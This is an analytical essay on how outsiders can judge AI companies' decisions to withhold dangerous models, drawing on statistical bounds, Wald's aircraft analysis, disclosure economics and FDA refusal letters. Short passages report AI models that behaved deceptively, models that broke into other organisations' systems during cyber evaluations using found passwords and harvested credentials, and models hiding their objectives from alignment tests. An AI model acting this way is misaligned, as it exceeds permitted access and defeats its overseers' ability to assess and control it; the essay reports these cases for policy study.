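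Comparing companies can also narrow the bounds, but this requires another assumption. Suppose a second company's figures show that between 10% and 20% of its candidates were dangerous. If both companies produced dangerous candidates at the same rate, then, leaving chance aside, that rate would have to lie where their two ranges overlap, between 10% and 20%. The company with 25 candidates would have caught between 60% and 80% of its dangerous models. Manski illustrates the method with three clinicians whose patients might reasonably have the same chance of survival. The assumption is less plausible for two AI companies with different models and training methods.

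Facts about the stopped models would be more convincing than any of these assumptions. The table shows that the first confirmed catch matters most. If an independent tester established that one of the five was dangerous, the lowest possible share caught would rise from zero to 50%, while a confirmed false alarm would lower the highest possible share only from 83% to 80%. The test results behind each stop would help, as would letting outsiders retest the stopped models. Even a complete answer would describe only these 25 candidates, and a company that caught one of two dangerous models might do much better or worse next year.

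These bounds assume that testers found every dangerous model among the 20 releases. With no limit on how many they missed, the share of models that are dangerous could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. The share of dangerous models caught could still be anywhere from 0 to 5/6, but that range becomes much harder to narrow. If the company proved that all five stopped models were dangerous, it would seem to have caught five out of six. But if four more dangerous models sit unnoticed among the releases, it caught only five out of ten. Evidence of harm after release would therefore also help outsiders judge the stops.

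A range from 0 to 83% is too wide to rank companies by. William Cochran helped to propose a similarly cautious treatment of missing survey answers in 1954, then played it down in 1977 because the resulting margins were too large to be useful. But a single figure would depend on an assumption about the five stopped models, and a reader who rejected that assumption would have no reason to accept the figure.

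### Wald's missing aircraft

Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, faced a related problem during the Second World War. He studied how likely a plane was to survive a hit, but he had damage records only for planes that came back. In the popular story, the military wanted to add armour where returning planes had the most holes, and Wald told them to protect the engines instead, because planes hit there hadn't returned. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda contain nothing about what the military should do, although his colleague W. Allen Wallis later recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the most-hit parts.

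The memoranda contain a way to estimate what happened to the missing planes. The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), which reprinted them in 1980, notes that analysts used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. In one made-up example from Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), 400 planes leave and 380 return. Of those that return, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all 20 missing planes, and that a plane has the same chance *q* of surviving each hit, however many it has already taken.

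The 32 planes that returned with one hit are what remains of a larger group, all the planes on course to take exactly one hit. If a share *q* of that group survived, it must have had 32/*q* planes in it. A plane on course to take two hits has to survive both, which happens with probability *q*², so that group had 20/*q*² planes. Together the groups must account for the 80 planes that didn't return unharmed:

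$$\frac{32}{q}+\frac{20}{q^2}+\frac{4}{q^3}+\frac{2}{q^4}+\frac{2}{q^5}=80$$

The solution is about 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane about 15% of the time. That rate implies that about 38 planes were hit exactly once, including about six of the 20 missing planes. About eight of the missing planes were hit twice.

The 80 on the right-hand side is 400 minus 320, so the calculation works only because Wald knew how many planes had left. The same 380 returning planes would mean that every hit was survivable if 380 had left, but that the chance of surviving a hit was about 58% if 500 had left. Someone who sees only released AI models has the same problem, because they can examine those models but don't know how many were considered for release.

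Wald also needed to know where enemy fire tended to land. In another example, engines made up 26.9% of a plane's surface but had only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. If fire lands evenly across the surface, planes hit in the engines often failed to return, and Wald calculated that a single engine hit brought down a plane 39% of the time, compared with 5% for the fuselage. But he pointed out that returning planes alone can't show where fire lands. If none of them has a hit in some area, hits there may always be fatal, or the enemy may never hit that area. Similarly, if no released model can help to make a biological weapon, the company may have caught every candidate that could, or it may never have built one.

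Wald proposed getting the missing fact from elsewhere, either from what was known about the spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they landed. An AI company could similarly give its evaluators models with planted faults and count how many of the faults they find. That would measure how well the tests detect those faults, but not whether managers act on the results.

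When Wald couldn't justify an exact assumption, he calculated limits instead. In one example, he assumed that the chance of surviving each further hit was between 80% and 90% of the chance of surviving the one before, and found that a plane's chance of surviving its first hit lay between 84.4% and 97.4%. In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) sees this as a forerunner of Manski's bounds. Both methods can use partial knowledge about missing cases, but they require at least the number of missing cases.

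### Repair and deterrence

The figures change if Company A repairs the 180 dangerous candidates it caught instead of withholding them. It then releases 960 models, of which 20, or 2.1%, are dangerous. Its sensitivity is still 90%, but the only models it withholds are the 40 acceptable ones it misjudged as dangerous. Anyone who judged the company only by the models it withheld would wrongly conclude that it had caught no dangerous models.

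Unreported repairs also invalidate the bounds for the company with 25 candidates. If it had fixed four dangerous models before releasing them, and all five stopped models were dangerous, it would have caught nine of ten dangerous models. So 5/6 is the upper limit only if outsiders know that the company made no repairs. To count repairs, outsiders would need to know what each model was like before the company changed it.

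Deterrence is even harder to detect. A company might develop 1,000 models, 200 of which would be dangerous if developers didn't expect a test. Because they do expect one, they fix 180 of them early, leaving 20 dangerous candidates. If the tests miss all 20, their sensitivity is zero, even though the gatekeeping prevented 180 dangerous models. Complete figures on candidates, stops and repairs wouldn't reveal this deterrence, because they would be the same if developers had built safer models for some other reason.

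Anthropic says its own policy had this kind of effect. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models that reached certain capability levels. In a retrospective published with the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) writes that the rules pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, mainly for content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. The company switched on the stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, in May 2025. If this account is right, the policy's main success appears in the public record as a release.

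Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, believes that without something like it, Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) in the areas it covered. He says researchers worked on classifiers largely because of the policy, and many other teams had to cooperate, including those that ran the product, handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests and decided which customers could have exemptions. He thinks they cooperated mostly because the policy was a public goal with the leadership's support, which made it awkward for anyone to get in the way. He doesn't believe that any leading company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. If he's right on both points, we should expect almost no stops even from a policy that works.

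Karnofsky also says the pressure stopped helping at the next level of safeguards, which would have required protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to achieve that in time without drastically slowing development. Staff had no realistic target, so the urgency disappeared. He has doubts about the earlier success too. He is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks deserved so much effort, and he worries that the focus on protecting models from theft drew attention away from ordinary security work.

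The retrospective suggests that even the company may not know how to fill in the missing cells of a table like the one above. Anthropic found its capability thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months after switching on the ASL-3 safeguards, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high. Anthropic therefore can't say whether the safeguards made a dangerous model acceptable or were added to a model that was already acceptable, so even full disclosure would not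 show which column some candidates belong in.

A weakness of the retrospective is that Anthropic is judging its own policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, make the same criticism of the new version, under which the company sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public Risk Reports. They say it will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic also published the retrospective to justify dropping its commitment to pause. Claiming that the safeguards worked makes the company look good, and claiming that the thresholds were ambiguous supports the change it wanted to make. Karnofsky had argued for that change for about a year. His admission that the old rules put pressure on risk assessments is more believable because it casts doubt on the company's past judgements, but it was also an argument for the new policy.

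Outsiders can test how well Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks, but they can't observe what the company would have built without the policy. Some other companies have introduced classifiers for biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. Anthropic presents this as a sign of its influence, and it may be, but any company whose models were getting better at biology might eventually have built them anyway. Dated internal plans from before and after September 2023 could help separate the two explanations, because they would show what Anthropic's staff already intended to build.

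## What a company's announcement or silence tells an outsider

A company that stops a candidate model can usually decide whether to tell outsiders, and they may learn something from that choice. Economists have studied such choices since the early 1980s, mostly using examples in which sellers know more about their products than buyers do.

### When silence gives a seller away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may reveal even bad results without any law forcing them to. Suppose a laboratory has given five sellers' products different grades, from 1 (worst) to 5. Each seller can publish its grade or keep quiet, but can't fake it. If all five kept quiet, buyers would expect an average product, a 3. The sellers with a 4 and a 5 would do better by publishing, so they do. Buyers then know that the quiet sellers have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so the seller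 with the 3 publishes as well. The remaining two grades average 1.5, so the seller with the 2 also publishes. Only the worst seller is still quiet, and buyers can infer that its grade is 1. Economists call this unravelling.

Unravelling requires strong conditions. Buyers have to know that every seller has a certificate, publishing it has to cost nothing, and everyone has to agree on which grades are good. Buyers also have to follow the reasoning to the end, and many people don't.

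Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this theory with a two-player game. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to the receiver, but couldn't lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. Senders showed high numbers and held back low ones, although the theory predicts that they would show every number above 1. Many receivers guessed too high when they were shown nothing, instead of guessing 1 as the theory predicts, so it was sensible for senders to hide low numbers. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and how much they held back depended strongly on those predictions.

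Receivers were too trusting without repeated feedback. Outsiders who follow AI companies are in much the same position. They rarely find out what a company's silence concealed, so they have little chance to learn how suspicious to be.

### When silence is ambiguous

In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that buyers know whether a seller has a result to publish. Imagine 100 sellers. Fifty have no certificate and can't prove that they have none. The other 50 have one, with ten sellers at each grade. Suppose the sellers with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet. Buyers then face 70 quiet sellers, most of whom have nothing to hide, and the average grade among them is

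$$\frac{50\times 3+10\times 1+10\times 2}{70}\approx 2.6$$

A seller with a 2 gains by hiding in this group, while a seller with a 3 does better by publishing. No seller has a reason to switch, so the unravelling stops there. Bad results are easier to hide when many sellers have no results. If 90 of the 100 sellers had certificates, 18 at each grade, only the sellers with a 1 would hide, because the quiet group would average about 1.7.

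Both disclosure models apply to AI companies. Once a company has released a model, everyone knows it exists and can reasonably expect the company to have tested it. Missing results therefore invite suspicion, as OpenAI found when it released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card of its own. Dye's model applies to candidates stopped before release, because outsiders don't know whether they existed. A company that announces nothing for three months may have shelved a model or may not have had one ready, so even a very sceptical reader can't conclude from silence alone that it stopped one.

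The ambiguity disappears once outsiders know that a particular candidate exists, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. A company could also remove much of it by publishing only the number of its candidates, even if it explained none of its decisions.

### Why a company would announce or hide a stop

News that a company has stopped a model may please people who worry about AI and upset the company's shareholders. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) concerns firms in this position, which don't know what their audience wants to hear. An announcement might delight one audience and alarm another, whereas silence gets a middling reaction from both, so a cautious company may prefer silence.

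A company may announce that it has withheld a model to build a reputation for caution, which may help it win over regulators, nervous customers and new staff. The State of AI, a website, reports that one recruit, Coxon, joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. An announcement can also advertise the company's technical ability, since it implies that the company built a model too good at hacking to sell. A company that expects a leak may also want to speak first and choose the wording.

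California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a frontier model publicly, and New York's RAISE Act will require the same from the start of 2027, according to the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*. A model that never reaches the public doesn't trigger that report, so the law gives a company less reason to disclose it.

Companies also have several reasons to keep quiet. Investors may see a stop as lost revenue, or as a sign that the company will give up revenue again. Competitors learn that they have an opening, and perhaps which line of research produced such a capable model. A public statement that the company knew about a danger could help people who sue it after a later model causes similar harm. The liability could be very large. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has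 warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Finally, the company may have to admit a weakness. If it says it shelved a model for deceiving users, people will ask whether its methods for making models honest have stopped working, and whether the models it already sells have the same fault.

### Whether "too dangerous to release" is marketing

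Sceptics see such announcements as advertising. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also implies that it is extraordinarily capable, and outsiders can't test a withheld model to check. The claim reaches customers, investors and possible recruits, and newspapers print it for free. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, describes support for safety and regulation as part of Anthropic's brand identity, and notes that the company opposed one Californian safety bill, SB 1047, before endorsing the much weaker SB 53. The State of AI calls existential risk "an unusually cheap thing" for Anthropic to discuss, because it distinguishes the company from its rivals.

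A company might sincerely make many cautious decisions and, without lying, publicise only those that make its technology look powerful. The known cases fit this fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves announced the three stops they attributed to a model's capabilities (GPT-2, Claude Mythos Preview and Astra). They were less open about the two models that behaved deceptively, the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6.1 Astra. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a count of announced stops will probably overrepresent those that make a company's technology look powerful.

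A company may also lose less by holding back a model than it seems to. *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later. Staff could use the model for their own work throughout that time. A company that is short of computing power also gives up less by withholding an expensive model, because it couldn't have served many customers with it. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has admitted underestimating its computing needs in the past.

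The best reply to the suspicion that a company is withholding a model for publicity is that withholding a finished product loses revenue, which a warning alone need not do. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month. If holding back a new flagship model for a month cost a company of that size 5% of its sales, a figure used only for illustration, it would lose about $280 million, which is a lot to spend on publicity. Customers do seem to care which company has the better model. Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, and Mowshowitz connects this with a period when its models compared less well with others in practical use. Outsiders could estimate the cost of a particular delay by comparing sales before and after the model's release, though they would have to allow for everything else that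 changed.

This reply is most convincing for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI probably gave up real sales and calling a model more deceptive than its predecessor is poor advertising. The reply is less convincing for Mythos, which approved organisations could use and which Anthropic made sound formidable.

Anthropic has accepted losses over another principle. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, Nolan reports. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on whether a publicly traded AI company could still pause, calls the cost to Anthropic "real and continuing". But the dispute was about how a customer could use models already on sale, so it's only indirect evidence that Anthropic would hold back a new one.

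A company can have sincere reasons for withholding a model and also enjoy the publicity, so an announcement that is good marketing can still be evidence of sincerity. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often sincere companies make such announcements than insincere ones do.

### How far an announcement should move an observer

Call a company sincere if its test results really do change its release decisions. Call it insincere if they never do, although it may describe an ordinary commercial delay as caution. Bayes' rule tells an observer how to update after an announced stop:

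$$\frac{P(\text{sincere}\mid\text{announcement})}{P(\text{insincere}\mid\text{announcement})}=\frac{P(\text{sincere})}{P(\text{insincere})}\times\frac{P(\text{announcement}\mid\text{sincere})}{P(\text{announcement}\mid\text{insincere})}$$

Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as not, so the first ratio on the right is 1. A sincere company stops a model in 60% of years but announces only a third of its stops, to avoid worrying investors. In 20% of years, an insincere company has a delay it can pass off as caution, and it always does so. Both kinds of company therefore announce a stop in 20% of years, so the second ratio is also 1. After an announcement, the observer should still think the chance of sincerity is 50%, even though sincere companies stop models far more often.

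Now suppose that sincere companies announce half of their stops, and so make an announcement in 30% of years. Insincere companies falsely describe only half of their delays as caution, because they fear that a former employee will expose them, and so make an announcement in 10% of years. The second ratio is then 3, and an announcement raises the chance that the company is sincere from 50% to 75%. An observer who started at 20% would end at about 43%. Silence is much weaker evidence in this example. After a year with no announcement, the observer who started at 50% should drop only to about 44%, because most companies of either kind announce nothing in most years.

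The ratio could also be below 1. If the strongest marketing sceptics were right and insincere companies made these announcements three times as often as sincere ones, an announcement should lower the observer's estimate from 50% to 25%.

Nobody has enough cases to measure the ratio, but the details of a case can suggest whether it is high or low. It should be higher when the stated reason is embarrassing to the company, when the company gave up a product that people were waiting for, or when an outside tester saw the results. It should be closer to 1 when the company praises the model's abilities and keeps using it. Several announcements from one company shouldn't count as independent evidence, because an insincere company has a reason to make another if the first brought good publicity.

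Even certainty about sincerity would settle only part of the question, because a sincere company can have poor tests.

### Whether a stock market listing changes the incentives

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), which a company must submit before it first sells shares to the American public. It has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. A listing changes what a company risks by making misleading statements, and it may also change how much it costs the company to stop a model.

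Investors can sue a company under US Rule 10b-5 if it misleads them about something that matters to the value of its shares. The State of AI argues that this kind of liability separates the risk warnings in a prospectus from Anthropic's earlier talk about danger, which helped its brand and had little downside for the company. The law firm Debevoise, in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), advises drug companies not to describe something as a mere possibility once it has happened. This advice would apply equally well to AI. A listed AI company that had just shelved its flagship model would take a legal risk if it told investors only that safety tests "could" delay a product.

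Securities law restricts silence less than it restricts misleading statements. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that the part of Rule 10b-5 on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure silence. The rules for a prospectus are stricter, because a company can also be liable for leaving out a required fact. Once listed, a company must report certain events within days, but a decision to shelve an unreleased product isn't in itself one of them. A listing should therefore make a company's announcements more believable but leave much of the ambiguity about its silence.

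Anthropic's filing shows that securities law can lead companies to disclose safety information. Mills reports that its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. In its section, Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. The press had already reported incidents of this kind at Anthropic, so the filing may have mainly added detail. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warns that its models are getting better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This matters for gatekeeping because the quality of the tests limits the quality of the release decision.

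Readers differ on how frank the filing is. Mills calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. Both could be right, because Mills compares Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz knows what it usually says about itself. If Mowshowitz is right, the prospect of shareholders has already made the company quieter about the sacrifices an outsider would most like to hear about.

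Shareholders will have little formal power to punish Anthropic for withholding a model. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against its mission and the interests of people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders' company holds 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. These arrangements protect managers who withhold a model, but the share price could still fall. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that the public benefit status could itself lead some investors to value the shares less.

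Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers may matter more than its shareholders' votes. Mills and Mowshowitz estimate that the company has committed roughly $750 billion to $800 billion to computing. Some of its agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, and Mills notes that a missed obligation could trigger defaults elsewhere. These terms would make a long pause harder to afford. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) therefore urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. The sceptical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company was worth about $4 billion in 2023, when it promised to pause development if safety fell behind. Keeping that promise would have cost far more by February 2026, when the company dropped it.

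One comparison from before the filing suggests how a coming listing might affect what companies say. In early September 2026, OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which was closer to going public, told its customers that new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. But OpenAI had just rated Astra as Critical and had recently dealt with the Hugging Face incident, so it had good reasons to sound cautious whatever its plans for a listing. Anthropic may simply have improved its safeguards to block fewer harmless questions.

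Securities law works best when someone can compare a company's statement with an independent record. The US Food and Drug Administration now publishes its letters declining to approve drugs, often soon after sending them, so investors can check a company's account against the regulator's reasons. The law firm Debevoise tells companies to assume that any such letter will become public. No regulator writes such a letter when an AI company shelves a model. Unless an employee, an outside tester or a court reveals the internal test results, investors have only the company's account.

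## What happened when drug regulators' refusals were counted

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. For decades it kept most of its refusals confidential, so the public usually heard of one only if the company chose to announce it. Outsiders similarly depend on AI companies to learn about withheld models. But the FDA had every refusal on file, and its researchers have twice compared those files with what companies told the public.

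The FDA can refuse a drug at two points. After a company applies, the agency has 60 days to check whether the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the FDA sends a refuse-to-file letter listing the problems. Otherwise, reviewers assess the evidence on safety, effectiveness and manufacturing quality. If they can't approve the drug in its current form, the FDA sends a complete response letter, which describes the faults and often how to correct them. After either letter, the company can fix the problems and apply again.

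Until 2025, the FDA usually published these letters only if it later approved the drug, although companies could publish them at any time. System cards have a similar gap, because the public would probably never have heard about the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot if Anthropic had abandoned the model.

### Refusals to review an application

*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers the years 2008 to 2017. Companies submitted 2,475 applications of the types covered, either to sell a drug or to extend an approved one to new uses or patients. The FDA refused to review 98 of them, or 4.0%. It refused a few of these twice, so it sent 103 letters. The researchers then searched press releases and filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, up to July 2019 for mentions of the letters.

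Companies had disclosed 16 of the 103 refuse-to-file letters. An outsider relying on company statements would have estimated the refusal rate at about 0.6%, roughly a sixth of the true figure. Adding the earlier letters that the FDA sometimes publishes when it approves a drug would have raised the estimate to only 1.5%.

| Where an outsider looked | Letters found | Apparent refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
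| Company statements | 16 | 0.6% |
| Company statements and FDA approval files | 37 | 1.5% |
| The FDA's complete internal files | 103, for 98 applications | 4.0% |

The first two rates treat each letter as a separate application. All three rates require the total number of applications. Outsiders could roughly estimate that total for new drugs, because companies announce about 88% of those applications, according to earlier research that Chahal and colleagues cite. Outsiders have no comparable figure for candidate AI models.

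The letters in the FDA's approval files are also a misleading sample, because all 29 concerned applications that the FDA later approved. By July 2019, the FDA had approved only 38 of the 98 refused applications. Companies had resubmitted 53, and those that succeeded typically won approval more than two years after the original submission. Companies had still not resubmitted another 37, a median of about six years after the first letter. Someone who read only the 29 letters would conclude that a refusal merely delays a drug. The 38 approved applications resemble repaired AI models and the 37 resemble abandoned ones, and the approval files could contain letters only for the 38.

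A company can insist on a full review despite a refuse-to-file letter. Four did, and the FDA approved none of their applications. This is weak evidence that the early refusals were justified. The same agency made both decisions, and even if half of such applications deserved approval, all four would fail about one time in 16.

Companies disclosed even less about why the FDA had refused them. Chahal and colleagues identified 644 separate reasons in the letters, and companies mentioned 35 of them (5.4%), including 11 of the 196 to do with safety or effectiveness. No company published a full letter. About 85% of all the reasons were scientific or technical, so most of the unmentioned ones were too.

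These figures probably overstate how much the companies disclosed, because the researchers counted even a vague or partial mention as disclosure. But the researchers worked from the FDA's files, and outsiders can't check how they read the letters that are still secret. Two investigators coded the documents independently and agreed 91% of the time, so careless reading is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

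Even the FDA's complete files don't show all of its influence. The agency advises companies before they apply, and a company that follows the advice may avoid a refusal. In 27 of the 103 letters, the FDA noted that the company had not followed its earlier advice. Nobody knows how many more applications the FDA would have refused if other companies had also ignored its advice. Deterrence makes AI gatekeeping hard to judge for the same reason.

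Companies with shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35. Foreign companies without US-traded shares disclosed one of 26, although the researchers didn't search filings with foreign regulators. The private company that disclosed its letter did so in an SEC filing as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic described its models' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in the same kind of filing.

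This is the best evidence so far that a stock market listing makes companies more open about failures, but listed companies still did not disclose two thirds of their letters. Listed and private companies also differ in other ways, so securities law may not explain the whole gap. Small companies disclosed 11 of 51 letters and large ones five of 51, perhaps because a single refusal can threaten a small company's survival but hardly matters to a large company's investors. If so, a listed AI company would be more likely to disclose that it had stopped its flagship model than a minor one.

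### Refusals to approve a drug

*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie, Chahal and colleagues, 2015) similarly compared 61 complete response letters that the FDA sent between August 2008 and June 2013 with any matching press releases from the companies.

Companies issued a press release for 50 of the 61 letters (82%) refusing approval after a full review, so they disclosed these refusals far more often than refuse-to-file letters. The two studies covered different mixes of applications, but even for entirely new drugs, companies disclosed only seven of 20 refuse-to-file letters. Companies probably disclose more refusals after a full review because investors are by then waiting for the FDA's decision and would take silence as bad news. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-6.1 Astra, which people already knew about when the company shelved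 it.

The press releases were much less informative than this 82% suggests. The letters contained 687 separate statements about what was wrong, and the press releases matched 93 of them, or 14%. Thirteen press releases matched none of the FDA's statements, and another 11 letters had no press release, so for 24 of the 61 refusals the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a company press release.

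Some of the omissions were serious. In 32 letters the FDA called for a new clinical trial of safety or effectiveness, which can add years of work, and 19 of the press releases mentioned it. In seven letters the FDA reported more deaths among patients who took the drug than among those who didn't, and only one company mentioned this in its press release. Investors and patients would surely have wanted to know about the deaths, even though seven cases are few and such a difference can arise by chance.

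Lurie, then an FDA official, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that the information companies included in their press releases was typically accurate. A reader could therefore have found no errors in a press release and still not known that the drug might have killed people. AI companies' accounts of stopped models could mislead in the same way. For example, OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may be true but leave out the worst results.

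The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015) points out that no company published its complete response letter, and compares the 11 missing press releases to clinical trials whose results never appear.

### The FDA starts to publish its letters

The FDA had considered publishing the letters long before it did so. In 2010 its own transparency task force proposed that the agency disclose both kinds when it sent them. Drug companies replied that complete response letters contained confidential commercial information and that publishing them without permission would be illegal, according to *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015). The agency didn't adopt the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, later said he hadn't published the letters because the agency lacked the staff to black out confidential passages.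 He said industry objections had never been the problem, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

In July 2025, under Commissioner Marty Makary, the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters. It argued that companies often misrepresented its decisions, and cited its researchers' finding that companies had left out 85% of its concerns about safety and effectiveness. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, wrongly reported the 85% as a share of companies rather than of concerns.

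But this first batch was itself truncated, because it contained only letters about applications that the FDA had since approved. Anyone who used it to estimate how often refused drugs reach patients would have got 100%, whatever the true figure. The batch probably also made the reasons for refusal look less serious than they are. A company can often correct a manufacturing fault and reapply, but a drug that doesn't work will usually never be approved, so a letter about it would be missing.

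The FDA went much further that September. Eglovitch (2025) reports in *FDA to publish CRLs ‘promptly’ as drugs are rejected* that the agency released 89 letters, sent since 2024, about drugs it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones promptly. If the agency had kept that promise, outsiders could have used the published refusals and approvals to calculate the share of its decisions that were refusals. The record would still have had gaps. Ulrich and Lurie (2025) note in *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* that the agency continued to withhold refuse-to-file letters and its refusals of medical devices and veterinary drugs.

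The legal basis for publishing the letters was doubtful from the start. An FDA regulation bars the agency from disclosing that an application exists before approval, unless its existence is already public. The FDA's online database, *Complete Response Letters*, lists that regulation among the sources of its authority to publish.

In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The firm formally asked the agency to give companies notice and a chance to object before publishing a letter, but it also argued that the releases were unlawful and should stop at once. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) reports that, of the 127 letters about unapproved drugs then in the database, the firm found at least 36 for which the application had not previously been public. The firm presented this as evidence that the FDA had broken its own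 rules. The count is also an estimate of how much the old secrecy had hidden, since the public hadn't known about the applications behind more than a quarter of these refusals. The firm had an interest in a high count, but anyone can check it against the published letters.

The petitioner also argued that publication lets competitors learn for free what a company spent months and a great deal of money finding out, and that bad publicity might lead a company to give up on a useful drug. The FDA sees much the same sharing of information as a benefit, because other developers can avoid repeating a mistake. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports that investors and analysts broadly supported the releases. Dickos and Butler accept that a letter gives only the FDA's side. They also point out that a company that went further than a petition and sued would struggle to keep its application secret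 in open court.

The FDA stopped publishing the letters after the petition. A government spokesperson confirmed the pause in July, and a few days later the agency posted 14 more letters, the oldest dated 23 April, Fierce Biotech (2026) reports. The last letter before the pause was dated 22 April, according to Fierce Biotech's earlier story, so the new letters start from the next day. The agency also proposed a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, and asked Congress for explicit permission to publish.

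The resumption may not have lasted. In October the FDA promised, in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), to be as forthcoming as possible about the scientific basis for its decisions. On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported that the releases seemed to have stopped again. Makary, who had championed them, resigned in May, and his acting successor resigned effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*).

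These interruptions make it harder to count refusals using the database. A month without new letters could mean that the FDA approved everything it reviewed or that it had stopped posting refusals, and a researcher has to follow the trade press to know which. AI companies could suspend a voluntary publication policy at least as easily.

### What Canada and Europe publish

Other regulators have published their refusals for years. Health Canada has posted the outcome of every new drug submission since December 2015. *New drug submissions in Canada* (Lexchin, 2023) used these postings to count 272 new drugs up to the end of 2022. Health Canada approved 257 and rejected two. Companies withdrew the other 13, one of which was later approved on a second attempt.

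Counting only Health Canada's formal rejections would give a refusal rate of 0.7%, but including the applications that companies withdrew raises it to 5.5%. Most of the withdrawals belong in the count, because in 11 cases the company withdrew after Health Canada had found faults that would have prevented approval. Staff at an AI company might likewise drop a model after a poor evaluation, before leadership had formally decided anything, and a count of official decisions to withhold models would miss it.

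Canada's record is complete, but Health Canada often says only that it found deficiencies in the data. The record is enough to calculate a refusal rate but not to judge whether the refusals were right.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes more about its refusals than the FDA does. It must give its reasons for refusing a drug (*The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA*, Clinical Research News, 2015). *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) reports that the EMA usually publishes an assessment or a set of questions and answers after a refusal or withdrawal. Companies can ask it to remove confidential passages, but they must justify each request, and the agency makes the final decision. The European system is good evidence that regulators can explain refusals without giving away trade secrets, though it doesn't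 settle whether American law allows the FDA to do the same.

Lexchin searched the FDA's and EMA's websites for the 15 drugs that had failed in Canada. Eight were missing from the FDA's website. The FDA did not report rejections during the period he studied, so he couldn't tell whether it had refused those drugs or the companies had never applied. Two drugs were missing from the EMA's website, but the EMA reports every outcome, so he could infer that the companies had probably never applied there.

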